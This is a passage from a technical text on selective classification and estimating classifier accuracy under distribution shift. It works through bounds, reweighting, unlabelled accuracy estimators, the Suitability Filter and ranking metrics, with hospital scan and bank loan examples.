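Each class can also have its own error bound. SCRIB (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) uses a black-box model's outputs on labelled validation cases to choose thresholds that control the error rate in each class. It uses these thresholds to build a set of plausible classes for each input, and refers the case when the set contains more than one. On sleep recordings, chest X-rays for COVID and heart-rhythm data, its error rates were 35% to 88% closer to their targets than those of the baseline methods.

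A bound for each true class has the further advantage of surviving label shift. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted cases of each class and shows why the class proportions drop out. For accepted bleeds, the error rate is

P(accepted and called "no bleeding" | bleed) / P(accepted | bleed).

Both probabilities concern bleeds only, so their ratio is the same whether bleeds make up 30% of scans or 5%. But the share of positive answers that are wrong rises as bleeds become rarer, as in the earlier comparison of emergency and out-patient scans. A radiologist who sees "bleeding" on the screen needs to know this share.

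### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary can defeat the certificate without changing the classifier or the rule. Suppose a fraudster finds one loan application that the bank's classifier wrongly approves with a low risk score. Submitting a thousand small variations of it could produce a thousand accepted errors. The calibration set was a random sample of ordinary applications, and the fraudster's aren't drawn from that population, so a certificate of 5%, or even 0.1%, doesn't limit the error rate among them.

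### Two worlds with the same inputs

Ordinary shifts also break the guarantee, and some can't be detected from unlabelled data. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 new applications, and its classifier predicts repayment for all of them with low risk scores. In world A, 50 of the applicants will default, while in world B, 400 will because a large local employer is about to close. The application forms, the classifier's predictions and the risk scores are identical in both worlds.

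Any method that uses only this information must give the same estimate of the error rate in both worlds. The true rates are 5% and 40%, so the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 22.5%, which is 17.5 points off in either world. More unlabelled applications or a larger second-stage model wouldn't help, and the same limit applies to every estimate of a batch's accuracy without labels. A few labels help a lot, because among 20 randomly chosen applicants the bank would expect one default in world A and eight in world B. However, it may have to wait months to see those defaults.

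The two worlds differ by concept shift, but a similar pair can exist under covariate shift. For example, the hospital might buy a new kind of scanner whose images resemble nothing in the calibration set. Even if the relationship between image and bleeding stays the same, the calibration labels contain no information about it for the new images. The detector might classify all of them correctly or misclassify most of them, and the hospital's existing data would be consistent with either case.

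*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies the corresponding problem in training a classifier, where the learner has labelled data from one population and only unlabelled data from another. Success depends on similarities between the two populations, so some assumption about how they are related is unavoidable.

### Reweighting under covariate shift

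If the shift is purely a covariate shift, and every kind of new input already appears in the calibration set, the old labels can still be used. The method gives each calibration case the weight

w(x) = frequency of x among new cases / frequency of x among calibration cases.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this weighting into conformal prediction.

Suppose 1,000 accepted calibration scans include 900 from scanner A, with 18 errors, and 100 from scanner B, with 10 errors. The overall error rate is 2.8%. The hospital then changes its scanner use so that each scanner supplies half of the accepted scans. A scan from A now gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a scan from B gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error rate is (18 × 0.56 + 10 × 5)/1,000, or 6%, which is above the 5% target that the unweighted rate seemed to meet.

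The estimate now depends heavily on the 100 scans from scanner B. A common rule of thumb, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also describes, gives the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 360, so the 1,000 weighted scans give about as precise an estimate as 360 unweighted ones would.

The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply directly to weighted counts. One solution is rejection sampling, in which the hospital keeps every scan from B and a random ninth of those from A. This leaves about 200 scans that follow the new mixture, so the ordinary bound is valid for them. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares this approach with a weighted version of Learn then Test and with weighted conformal prediction. The basic guarantee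 of weighted conformal prediction holds only on average over calibration sets. In one of the paper's examples, a rare kind of input becomes about 21 times as common while everything else barely changes. Bounds that depend only on the largest weight are then computed as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

Similar weights can correct for label shift. Priye and colleagues tested this on CLINC, a set of requests to an assistant, some of which it can't handle. When those requests rose to 30% of the total, the share of accepted answers that were right fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, but the rule then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

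They also changed the correct labels without changing the inputs, as in the two worlds. All the input weights are then 1, so reweighting has no effect. After a mild change, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the share of correct predictions to 91.3%, but coverage fell by about half. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated rule accepted no predictions.

The weights are known in these examples, but in practice users usually have to estimate them, for instance by training a model to tell new inputs from old ones, and errors in the weights carry over to the bound. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study how much this matters when the user also requires a minimum coverage, which prevents a rule from meeting its error limit by accepting almost nothing. They prove that if the user knows only a cap on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both limits in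 every case where they are achievable, however much data there is. Certification becomes possible if the user can divide the inputs into a fixed number of cells and assume that the shift changes only how common each cell is.

A guarantee is rarely available when the weights must be estimated. In 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues' method certified a rule in 583 when it had the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. Neither version certified a rule that broke its limits. A simpler method that treated estimated weights as exact broke the joint guarantee in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved a question-answering system from Wikipedia passages to news articles, their method did not certify any rule.

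## Estimating accuracy on a batch without labels

When a shift rules out a guarantee, the hospital may still want an estimate of its detector's accuracy. Suppose the detector has classified 1,000 scans from a new scanner, and no radiologist has checked any of them. Any estimate of the share it got right depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same, as the example of the bank's two worlds showed. The most common assumption is that a confidence of 0.9 still means a 90% chance of being right.

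### Averaging predicted correctness

Under that assumption, the estimated accuracy is the average of 1 − r(x) over the batch. If there is no second-stage model, it is the average of the classifier's highest class probability over the batch. In an invented example, a bank's classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 or 0.70.

| | Old loans | New loans, calibration holds | New loans, calibration fails |
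|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers at 0.95 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy of answers at 0.95 | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy of answers at 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Estimated accuracy | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 80% | 70% |

The estimate is exact on the old loans, and it stays exact when hard applications become more common, as long as each confidence level is as accurate as before. In the last column, both levels have become ten points less accurate but the estimate doesn't change, so the bank sees a drop of 5 points when the real drop is 15. A bigger batch wouldn't fix this. With 10,000 loans, chance variation adds only about 0.4 points of uncertainty, so the estimate looks precise even though it is wrong.

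NannyML, a Belgian company that makes monitoring software, uses this kind of average in its *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)*. With two classes, CBPE can also use the same probabilities to estimate the number of correct warnings and false alarms. An answer of "default" with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a correct warning and 0.2 of a false alarm, and these fractions are summed over the batch. CBPE needs calibrated probabilities and a large enough batch. For calibration, NannyML splits the old labelled data into three folds and tests whether isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies, improves it. This check uses only old data, so it can't show whether the probabilities are still calibrated after the shift.

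NannyML's later research found that covariate shift can spoil calibration. Suppose that 90% of the old loans at confidence 0.95 went to salaried borrowers, for whom the classifier was right 97% of the time, and 10% to self-employed borrowers, for whom it was right 77% of the time, giving an average of 95%. If self-employed borrowers make up 60% of the new loans at that level, accuracy there falls to 85%, as in the table, even though the classifier is as accurate as before for each kind of borrower. NannyML's *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE)* handles this by reweighting the old loans to match the new mix before recalibrating. This method would find the 85% if it estimated the weights well and the drop didn't come from concept shift.

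### Estimates from confidence alone

Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates accuracy on a new batch by assuming that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does. For example, if a classifier had 85% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.92 on old loans, and its average confidence on new loans is 0.88, DoC estimates that it is right on 81% of the new loans.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If the classifier was right on 850 of 1,000 old loans, ATC sets the threshold at the confidence that exactly 850 of them exceed, say 0.64. If 780 of 1,000 new loans exceed 0.64, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The confidences needn't be calibrated, and the 850 loans above the threshold needn't be the ones the classifier got right, but ATC assumes that the share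 above the threshold will still match the accuracy on new data.

*ALSA* (2025) compares these methods with its own, which learns reference points, or anchors, in the space of the classifier's raw outputs. The figures below show the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 contain newly collected test images, and CIFAR-10C contains artificially corrupted ones.

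| Test images | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | ALSA-E | ALSA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.82 | 4.69 | 1.27 | 2.83 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 7.97 | 7.84 | 4.59 | 0.61 | 4.19 |
| CIFAR-10C | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 5.09 | 4.18 |

DoC beats average confidence by 0.13 points in every row. It differs from average confidence only by subtracting the gap between confidence and accuracy on the old images, so that gap was apparently about 0.13 points. On the new images, the gap was 5 to 8 points.

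ATC was much better, but it still missed by 4.59 points on CIFAR-10.2. One version of ALSA reduced that error to 0.61 points but did worse than ATC on the other two sets. Someone with an unlabelled batch can't tell which row of the table it resembles, so I would treat a 5-point miss as normal for any of these methods.

Classes of unequal size cause a separate problem. Suppose 90% of the detector's answers are "no bleeding", with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 95%, and the other 10% are "bleeding", with an average confidence of 71% and an accuracy of 80%. Confidence and accuracy both average 93.5%, because the slight overconfidence in the many "no bleeding" answers offsets the larger underconfidence in the few "bleeding" answers. If half the answers in a new batch are "bleeding", average confidence is 83.5% and accuracy is 87.5%, even though each kind of answer is as reliable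 as before.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. The paper's tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately, for instance by fitting one temperature per class, and combines several confidence scores. Over six tasks and 6,572 test settings, its estimation error was 43% lower than that of earlier methods on real-world classification and more than 50% lower on segmentation (labelling an image pixel by pixel). MOVAL can also estimate sensitivity and precision, which hospitals usually care about more than accuracy. A buyer who receives the full probability vector can also fit the class temperatures, because the logarithms of the probabilities work as well as the raw outputs.

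Other recent methods use evidence besides confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) adds dispersity, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the classes. A classifier that suddenly calls nearly every photograph a cat has probably failed, however confident it is. But dispersity can mislead under label shift, since a detector that suddenly finds few bleeds may simply be reading out-patient scans. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimators take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose outputs become biased under shift. It adds a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as a second source of evidence. The five networks that Fang and colleagues trained to check the bleeding detector serve a similar purpose for single scans.

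### Learning from simulated damage

*Towards Automated Data Quality Management for Machine Learning* notes that monitoring the inputs for changes instead of estimating accuracy can produce false alarms, because a classifier may ignore the input that changed. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, likewise treat drift detection as a proxy for performance.

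Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2020), in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*, instead learn how a classifier's outputs change when its accuracy drops. For the bank, the procedure would go like this:

1. Someone who knows the data lists likely faults, such as missing incomes or misplaced decimal points.
2. A program damages copies of a labelled, held-out set of loans in these ways, to varying degrees.
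3. The bank runs the classifier on each copy and records its true accuracy, along with percentiles of its output probabilities.
4. It fits a regression model that predicts accuracy from the percentiles.
5. For each new batch, it computes the percentiles, predicts the accuracy and raises an alarm if the prediction is too low.

Each damaged copy is one training example for the regression model, so 200 copies of a set of 2,000 labelled loans give 200 examples. The method needs no new labels, because the damage changes the inputs but not the outcomes. It also doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because if missing incomes make the classifier overconfident, the regression model can learn that this pattern of outputs goes with low accuracy.

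Redyuk, Rukat and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*. They tested it with logistic regression and a neural network on three datasets, to which they added missing values, numeric outliers, swapped values and adversarial changes. In most cases the predicted accuracy was off by about one percentage point, and the method could tell slight drops from catastrophic failures. They left combinations of faults, and faults the method had not been trained on, to future work.

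Schelter and colleagues then tested more datasets, models and faults. They found that the predictions were reliable in most cases, though the method could still miss many failures. It also beat several baselines, even when the data contained faults that nobody had listed.

The Spanish bank BBVA has published an open-source version, *PerformancePredictor*, which by default feeds 21 percentiles to a random forest of 15 trees. When given a live batch, it compares the batch with the labelled data and adds simulated faults that imitate the differences. This helps with faults nobody thought of, as long as they show up in the inputs. BBVA found that the method sometimes still works under label shift, but warns that it can't detect every drop in accuracy.

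An unlisted fault will trigger the alarm if it changes the classifier's outputs in the same way as a listed one. For example, blank incomes and incomes recorded as zero might affect the outputs similarly. The alarm may miss a fault that lowers accuracy without producing a pattern the regression model has learned to associate with low accuracy.

Suppose a software error attaches each application form to the wrong applicant. The batch still contains the same forms, so the percentiles don't change. If 10% of applicants default and the classifier flags 10% of forms, random matching gives an accuracy of about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The regression model would still predict the old accuracy, say 92%. Adding this fault to the list wouldn't help, because the regression model would then have two training examples with identical percentiles and different accuracies.

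### A range around the estimate

When a batch's estimated accuracy is 88%, its true accuracy might lie between 87% and 89%, or anywhere between 70% and 95%. The usual standard error measures only chance variation, not the error caused by distribution shift.

Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, train a further model to predict how far off the estimate will be. Their estimate comes from a second-stage model that combines boosted trees with logistic regression, trained on held-out error labels. They average its scores instead of counting the answers it expects to be right, and found that this works better. (If every answer has a 90% chance of being right, counting would put accuracy at 100%.)

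The further model learns from simulated shifts in other datasets. The main simulation splits a dataset in two by one feature, such as income above or below a threshold, then draws old and new cases from the two sides in proportions that range from identical (no shift) to completely separate (no overlap). All the cases have labels, so Elder and colleagues could measure the error in each accuracy estimate and train an ensemble of ten boosted-tree models to predict its size. The most useful inputs came from random forests trained to tell old cases from new ones. If the forests can do this easily, the shift is large and the interval should be wide.

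They tested this on 15 tabular datasets, each time training on the other 14. Their measure penalises intervals too narrow to contain the true accuracy and intervals wider than necessary. The table gives the penalty for the second-stage model's estimates, averaged over several weightings of the two faults. In the nearest-neighbour test, they removed 50% to 70% of one part of the data, choosing the cases most or least similar to a random case.

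| Source of the interval | Cost, main simulation | Cost, nearest-neighbour test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| Bootstrap (repeated resampling of the batch) | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| One fixed width, tuned on simulated shifts | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Trained model | 1.33 | 0.97 |

The trained model was best in both tests, including the one with a kind of shift it hadn't trained on. But a fixed width tuned on simulated shifts also beat the bootstrap and is far simpler, so a bank with a few labelled datasets of its own could start with that.

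The intervals have no guarantee, and they account only for the kinds of shift in the simulations. Both simulations select existing cases without altering them, so every loan keeps its true outcome and the second-stage model is never trained on concept shift, such as a recession might cause. Elder and colleagues used only logistic regression and random forests as base classifiers, and they recommend training the second-stage model on the same kind of classifier as the one in use.

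A bound on accuracy is an alternative to a learned interval. Dis² (2023) searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. The more disagreement it finds, the more accuracy the first classifier might have lost. *ODD* (2025) tightens this bound by accounting for where the old and new data overlap. On image benchmarks, its bound was closer to the true accuracy than the Dis² bound but held somewhat less often. In these tests, both methods used a network's internal features, so a hospital with black-box access would need features from another network.

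### The Suitability Filter

The hospital often needs a decision more than an accuracy estimate. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on a new batch is more than a margin m below its accuracy on a labelled test set.

The detector's supplier, for example, first trains a logistic regression on held-out error labels. The regression uses features of the detector's output, such as the highest class probability, to predict the probability that an answer is right. The supplier then applies it to every case in a separate labelled test set and in the hospital's unlabelled batch, and compares the two average probabilities.

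The comparison is a non-inferiority test, which drug researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The filter starts by assuming that accuracy has dropped by more than m and approves the batch only if the data give strong evidence against that. An ordinary test starts by assuming no change, so a small batch could pass just because it contains too little evidence of a drop.

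Suppose average predicted correctness is 0.90 on 1,000 test scans and 0.88 on 1,000 hospital scans, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. The standard error of the difference is 0.0067. With a margin of 0.05, the drop of 0.02 is about 4.5 standard errors below the margin, and the batch passes because approval at the 5% level requires only about 1.64. With a margin of 0.03, the drop is only 1.5 standard errors below the margin, so the filter does not approve the batch. It would also not approve the batch at the wider margin if the hospital had sent only 20 scans.

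This calculation concerns predicted correctness, and the hospital wants to know about actual correctness. Let δ be predicted accuracy minus true accuracy. Then

predicted drop = true drop + δ(test) − δ(hospital).

If the logistic regression is calibrated on both the test scans and the hospital's scans, both values of δ are 0 and the test wrongly approves at most about 5% of batches whose accuracy has dropped by more than m. The same limit holds if the two values of δ are equal, because they cancel. The rate of wrong approvals can exceed 5% if the logistic regression overestimates accuracy more on the hospital's scans than on the test scans.

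Suppose true accuracy is 0.89 on the test set and 0.82 at the hospital. The predictions of 0.90 and 0.88 are then too high by 1 point and 6 points. The true drop is 7 points, yet the filter sees a drop of 2 and approves the batch at a margin of 5. The remedy is to replace m with

m′ = m + δ(test) − δ(hospital).

Here m′ is 5 + 1 − 6 = 0, so the predicted drop of 2 points no longer passes. The paper's formal definition of δ has the opposite sign, which would move the margin in the wrong direction, so anyone implementing the correction should check the sign. The supplier can measure δ on the test set, but measuring it at the hospital requires labelled hospital scans.

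The main experiments used satellite images from FMoW-WILDS, a benchmark with naturally occurring shifts. In about 29,000 runs, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%. The margin was 0, so a batch could pass only if the classifier looked significantly more accurate on it than on the test set.

Smaller drops were harder to detect. When calibration holds and the margin is 0, the filter should approve only about one in 20 batches that are exactly as accurate as the test set. A hospital that would tolerate a small drop needs a positive margin, and detecting every 3% drop at a margin of 0 doesn't show how often the filter would wrongly approve batches at a margin of 5%.

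The number of runs also overstates the evidence, because the 46 × 15 × 14 × 3 runs combine the same data in many ways and are far from independent. None of them used the adjusted margin. The results therefore show that the logistic regression's calibration carried over well enough to these satellite images, but they give little evidence about whether it would carry over to images from a new CT scanner.

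### Adding a small labelled sample

Once the hospital has labelled some scans to measure δ, it can also use them to estimate accuracy directly. If it labels 200 of 10,000 scans and the detector is right on 90% of those 200, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 2.1 percentage points.

Combining the labels with the predictions is slightly better. The hospital averages predicted correctness over all 10,000 scans, then subtracts the average amount by which the predictions were too high on the 200 labelled scans. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If the labelled scans were chosen at random, it removes the bias from poor calibration. When the predictions are calibrated and have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, about what 267 labels would give on their own. Most of the benefit comes from the labels, so it is worth labelling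 a small random sample whenever possible.

Having several classifiers for the same task can make estimates from a few labels more accurate. *Evaluating multiple models* (2025) describes SSME, which combines a few labels with the scores of several classifiers on unlabelled cases. It reduced the error of performance estimates by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone. This gain is much larger than the one in the example above, but the hospital would need more than one detector to get it.

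### When the old labels are selective

All the methods so far need old data with representative labels. Like the bank with its rejected applicants, a hospital may have labels only for some patients, such as those whose doctors ordered a test. If the classifier then moves to a hospital with different patients, the accuracy estimate has to correct for both the selective labels and the change in patients.

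In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate a black-box model's error in the new population when both distortions are present. For example, the new hospital might have more older patients than the old one, where they were rarely tested.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the old hospital | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with a label | 400 | 100 |
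| Error rate | 5% | 25% |
| Patients at the new hospital | 200 | 800 |

The labelled patients include 45 errors among 500 cases, a rate of 9%. Correcting only for the missing labels or only for the difference between the hospitals gives 15%. The true rate at the new hospital is 21%. Making both corrections recovers this rate by counting each labelled younger patient as half a new patient (200/400) and each labelled older patient as eight (800/100).

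Weighting alone is unstable, because a few patients with large weights can dominate the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore combine the weights with a model μ(x) that predicts the classifier's loss from the patient's data. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, μ(x) is an ordinary second-stage model trained on error labels. With N new patients, the estimate is

(1/N) × [sum of μ(x) over new patients + sum of w(x) × (loss − μ(x)) over labelled old patients],

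where w(x) is the number of new patients that a labelled old patient stands for. In practice, both μ and w have to be estimated, on different cases from those in the sums.

Suppose μ is right about younger patients but predicts a 20% error rate for older ones instead of 25%. Its average prediction for the new hospital's patients is 17%. On the 100 labelled older patients, μ is 5 points too low. Each has a weight of 8, so the correction adds 100 × 8 × 0.05 = 40 errors, or 4% of the new patients, which raises the estimate to 21%. If μ were right and the weights wrong, the differences between actual and predicted errors would average about zero, so the wrong weights would have little effect on the estimate. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in μ and w, so two moderately good models can give a very good estimate. Ulichney and Coston prove that ordinary 95% confidence intervals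 are valid in large samples if these errors shrink fast enough as the data grow.

The method depends on four assumptions:

- Among old patients with the same recorded data, whether someone has a label is unrelated to the outcome.
- The relationship between recorded data and outcome is the same in both populations.
- Every kind of old patient has some chance of getting a label.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common in the new population than in the old one.

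The data can't confirm either of the first two.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on records from eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the first experiment, they simulated the outcomes and the labelling so they would know the true error. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, but its advantage in typical overall error was less clear. A method that corrected only for the shift did about as well at one hospital, and a method that corrected only for selective labels did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

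The second experiment used real laboratory tests, such as troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. For low blood oxygen at one hospital and a hormone linked to heart failure at two hospitals, the paper's error estimate was well above the one that corrected only for selective labels. Nobody knows the outcomes for untested patients, so these results show that the choice of method matters, but not which estimate was right.

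The first assumption looks doubtful here. Doctors order a troponin test largely because of symptoms, but the recorded data covered only demographics, admission details and the type of intensive-care unit. Tested patients are probably sicker than untested ones with the same recorded data. In simulations where a hidden factor affected both testing and outcomes, the estimator handled mild violations about as well as any alternative, but every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger. Testing a random sample of patients who would otherwise go untested would be more reliable than any reweighting.

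## Testing across classifier families and data shifts

Before relying on a second-stage model, a hospital needs evidence that the model ranks the detector's errors better than simpler scores do and will keep doing so when the scans change. Published tests don't always provide this evidence, partly because the claim "it works with other classifiers" can mean different things.

### Three claims that need different tests

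| Claim | What the tester refits | What the tester holds out |
|---|---|---|
| The method works for many classifiers | The second-stage model, once per classifier | Cases |
| One fitted model works for another classifier | Nothing | The other classifier |
| A fitted model survives a new shift | Nothing | The shift |

Lahoti and colleagues trained a new Risk Advisor for each of their 27 pairings, so their results mainly support the first claim. A hospital that buys a different detector and keeps its old second-stage model is relying on the second claim. The Suitability Filter's tests on satellite images are relevant to the third claim.

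A second-stage model can transfer to another classifier if the two classifiers tend to fail on the same cases. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found this with language models. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on records of which questions several language models had answered correctly. The trained model predicted their errors better than predictors trained on a single model's records. It also worked for two models absent from its training records, one of them much larger than Qwen3-8B. Transfer from exam questions to trivia questions was harder, and the paper concludes that error prediction transfers better between model families than between datasets. Success on a new classifier is therefore weak evidence that a second-stage model will work on new data.

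A transferred predictor may also have learned only which questions most models get wrong. It would then miss the errors specific to a new model, which its buyer knows least about. Scoring the predictor only on questions that some models get right and others get wrong would help reveal this.

### A test that could justify deployment

For the hospital, a convincing test would go like this:

1. Write down the intended coverage, the smallest gain worth having and the largest loss that any group of patients may suffer.
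2. Choose base classifiers from several families, such as logistic regression, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. A hospital that will only ever use one detector can test that one alone, but the result then applies only to that detector.
3. Set aside whole shifts, such as one scanner model and one clinic. Don't use them to choose inputs or settings, or to decide when to stop training.
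4. Fit the second-stage model and its opponents on the same error labels.
5. Repeat the fitting with different random seeds and splits, and retrain the base classifiers too where possible.
6. Score each shift and each group of patients separately, and report the worst result beside the average.

The comparison should include at least the confidence baseline and a plain logistic regression on a few of the classifier's outputs, such as the top probability, its margin over the second-highest probability, and the predicted class. If a neural network that reads the whole scan can't outperform that regression, the hospital should use the regression.

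The baseline also has to be computed with enough numerical precision. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic puts it at a disadvantage. When the leading class's raw output exceeds the others by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1, so all such answers tie. For a vision transformer, a modern type of image network, this rounding lowered the baseline's error AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859. A vendor that reports probabilities to two decimal places creates many more ties. A second-stage model might then beat the baseline just by recovering the ranking lost to rounding, and asking the vendor for more decimals would be simpler.

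Separate results for each group matter because a pooled error AUROC can look good even when the score can't distinguish errors from correct predictions within any group. Suppose the detector is wrong on 2% of 1,000 emergency scans and 20% of 1,000 out-patient scans. A score that gives every emergency scan 0.02 and every out-patient scan 0.20 has a pooled AUROC of 0.73. Within each department its AUROC is 0.5, so it would not help a radiologist working through the out-patient scans. Pooling clean and shifted images causes the same problem, because a score that only detects the shift will seem to detect errors.

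If two scores are equally good, the worst of 77 independent comparisons between them will typically be about 2.4 standard errors below zero by chance. A poor result in one group is therefore a reason to collect more labels there before rejecting the model.

### Measures that mix accuracy with ranking

Error AUROC ignores accuracy, so a classifier that is usually wrong can score higher than one that is usually right. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates this with two invented stock-market models. One is right 95% of the time but always reports the same confidence, so its error AUROC is 0.5. The other is right 40% of the time, but its confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so its error AUROC is 1. An investor who can skip any trade would prefer the second model,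 but a hospital using a model like that to read scans would have to send 60% of them to a radiologist to avoid its errors.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. It is 0.05 for the first stock model and 0.12 for the second, so the first is better by AURC, although the second is better by AUROC. A low AURC can come from an accurate classifier, a good ranking or both.

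Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy from the comparison by subtracting the AURC that the same classifier would have with a perfect ranking. Galil and colleagues show that it still depends on accuracy. They compare two classifiers that give every answer the same confidence and so can't rank their answers. Excess AURC is 0.318 for the one that is 20% accurate and 0.178 for the one that is 80% accurate. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore divide excess AURC by its value for a random ranking. Their normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the accuracy.

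Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, change the quantity being averaged. Their measure, AUGRC, replaces selective risk with the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. Averaged over all coverages, this is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or error AUROC rises and the other stays the same. The AURC measures don't have this property, as two hypothetical detectors show. Each classifies 20 scans, numbered from safest to riskiest by its own risk score. Detector P is wrong on scans 1, 18, 19 and 20, and detector Q is wrong on scans 12 to 16.

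| Measure | Detector P | Detector Q | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% | P |
| Error AUROC | 0.75 | 0.73 | P |
| AUGRC | 0.060 | 0.081 | P |
| AURC | 0.195 | 0.106 | Q |
| Excess AURC | 0.169 | 0.065 | Q |
| Normalised AURC | 0.97 | 0.31 | Q |

P is more accurate and ranks its errors slightly better, yet all three AURC measures favour Q because P is wrong on the scan it ranks safest. At the lowest coverage, that scan is the only one accepted, so selective risk is 100%. The risk then falls to 50%, 33% and so on as coverage grows, and this one error contributes 0.18 of P's AURC of 0.195. An error in position 1 counts 5.4 times as much as an error in position 11 in AURC, but only about twice as much in AUGRC.

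On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had a more accurate classifier and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors were made with very high confidence. The images behind such errors were often ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few bad labels can determine which method has the better AURC.

However, Q is the better choice for a hospital that accepts only the 11 safest scans, where Q makes no errors and P makes one. If the hospital accepts 16 scans, P makes one error and Q makes five. Selective risk at the intended coverage is therefore the most useful figure for a buyer. The averages are useful to people who don't yet know what coverage they will use.

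Choosing between AUGRC and error AUROC is simpler when every score is for the same frozen classifier, because accuracy is then constant and both metrics rank the scores in the same order. AUGRC still helps by showing how much an improvement reduces accepted errors. If the classifier is 96% accurate, raising error AUROC by 0.02 lowers AUGRC by 0.02 × 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.0008, which is less than one accepted error per thousand scans, averaged over all coverages.

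### What 100 errors can establish

Suppose a test set has 2,500 scans, the detector is wrong on 100 of them, and a second-stage model has an error AUROC of 0.80. Hanley and McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error in 1982, and *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods* applies it to gene-expression data. With m errors, n correct answers and an AUROC of A, it is

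standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)},

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 2.64 and 170.6, which add up to 173.4. Dividing by 240,000 and taking the square root gives 0.027, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.85.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of errors. With the same 100 errors and ten times as many correct answers, the standard error would still be 0.027. If the 100 errors are spread evenly over five groups of patients, the standard error within each group is about 0.06.

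Now suppose the confidence baseline scores 0.78 on the same scans, 0.02 lower. If the two scores came from separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.038, nearly twice the gain. Testing both on the same scans helps, because a scan that is hard to rank tends to lower both AUROCs together. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* explains that the precision of the difference depends on the correlation ρ between the two. If their standard errors are equal, the standard error of the difference is approximately

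0.027 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)).

This comes to 0.027 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.017 for a correlation of 0.8. In both cases, a gain of 0.02 could easily arise by chance. It would reach the usual 5% significance level only if the correlation were above about 0.93, which might happen if the second-stage model adjusted the confidence score only slightly. With a correlation of 0.8, the hospital would need about 570 errors, or 14,000 scans, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02.

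The hospital can avoid estimating the correlation by using a paired bootstrap. *pROC*, a software package for comparing AUROCs, draws 2,000 random resamples of the cases, recomputes both AUROCs on each and measures how much the difference varies. When patients have several scans each, the hospital should resample whole patients.

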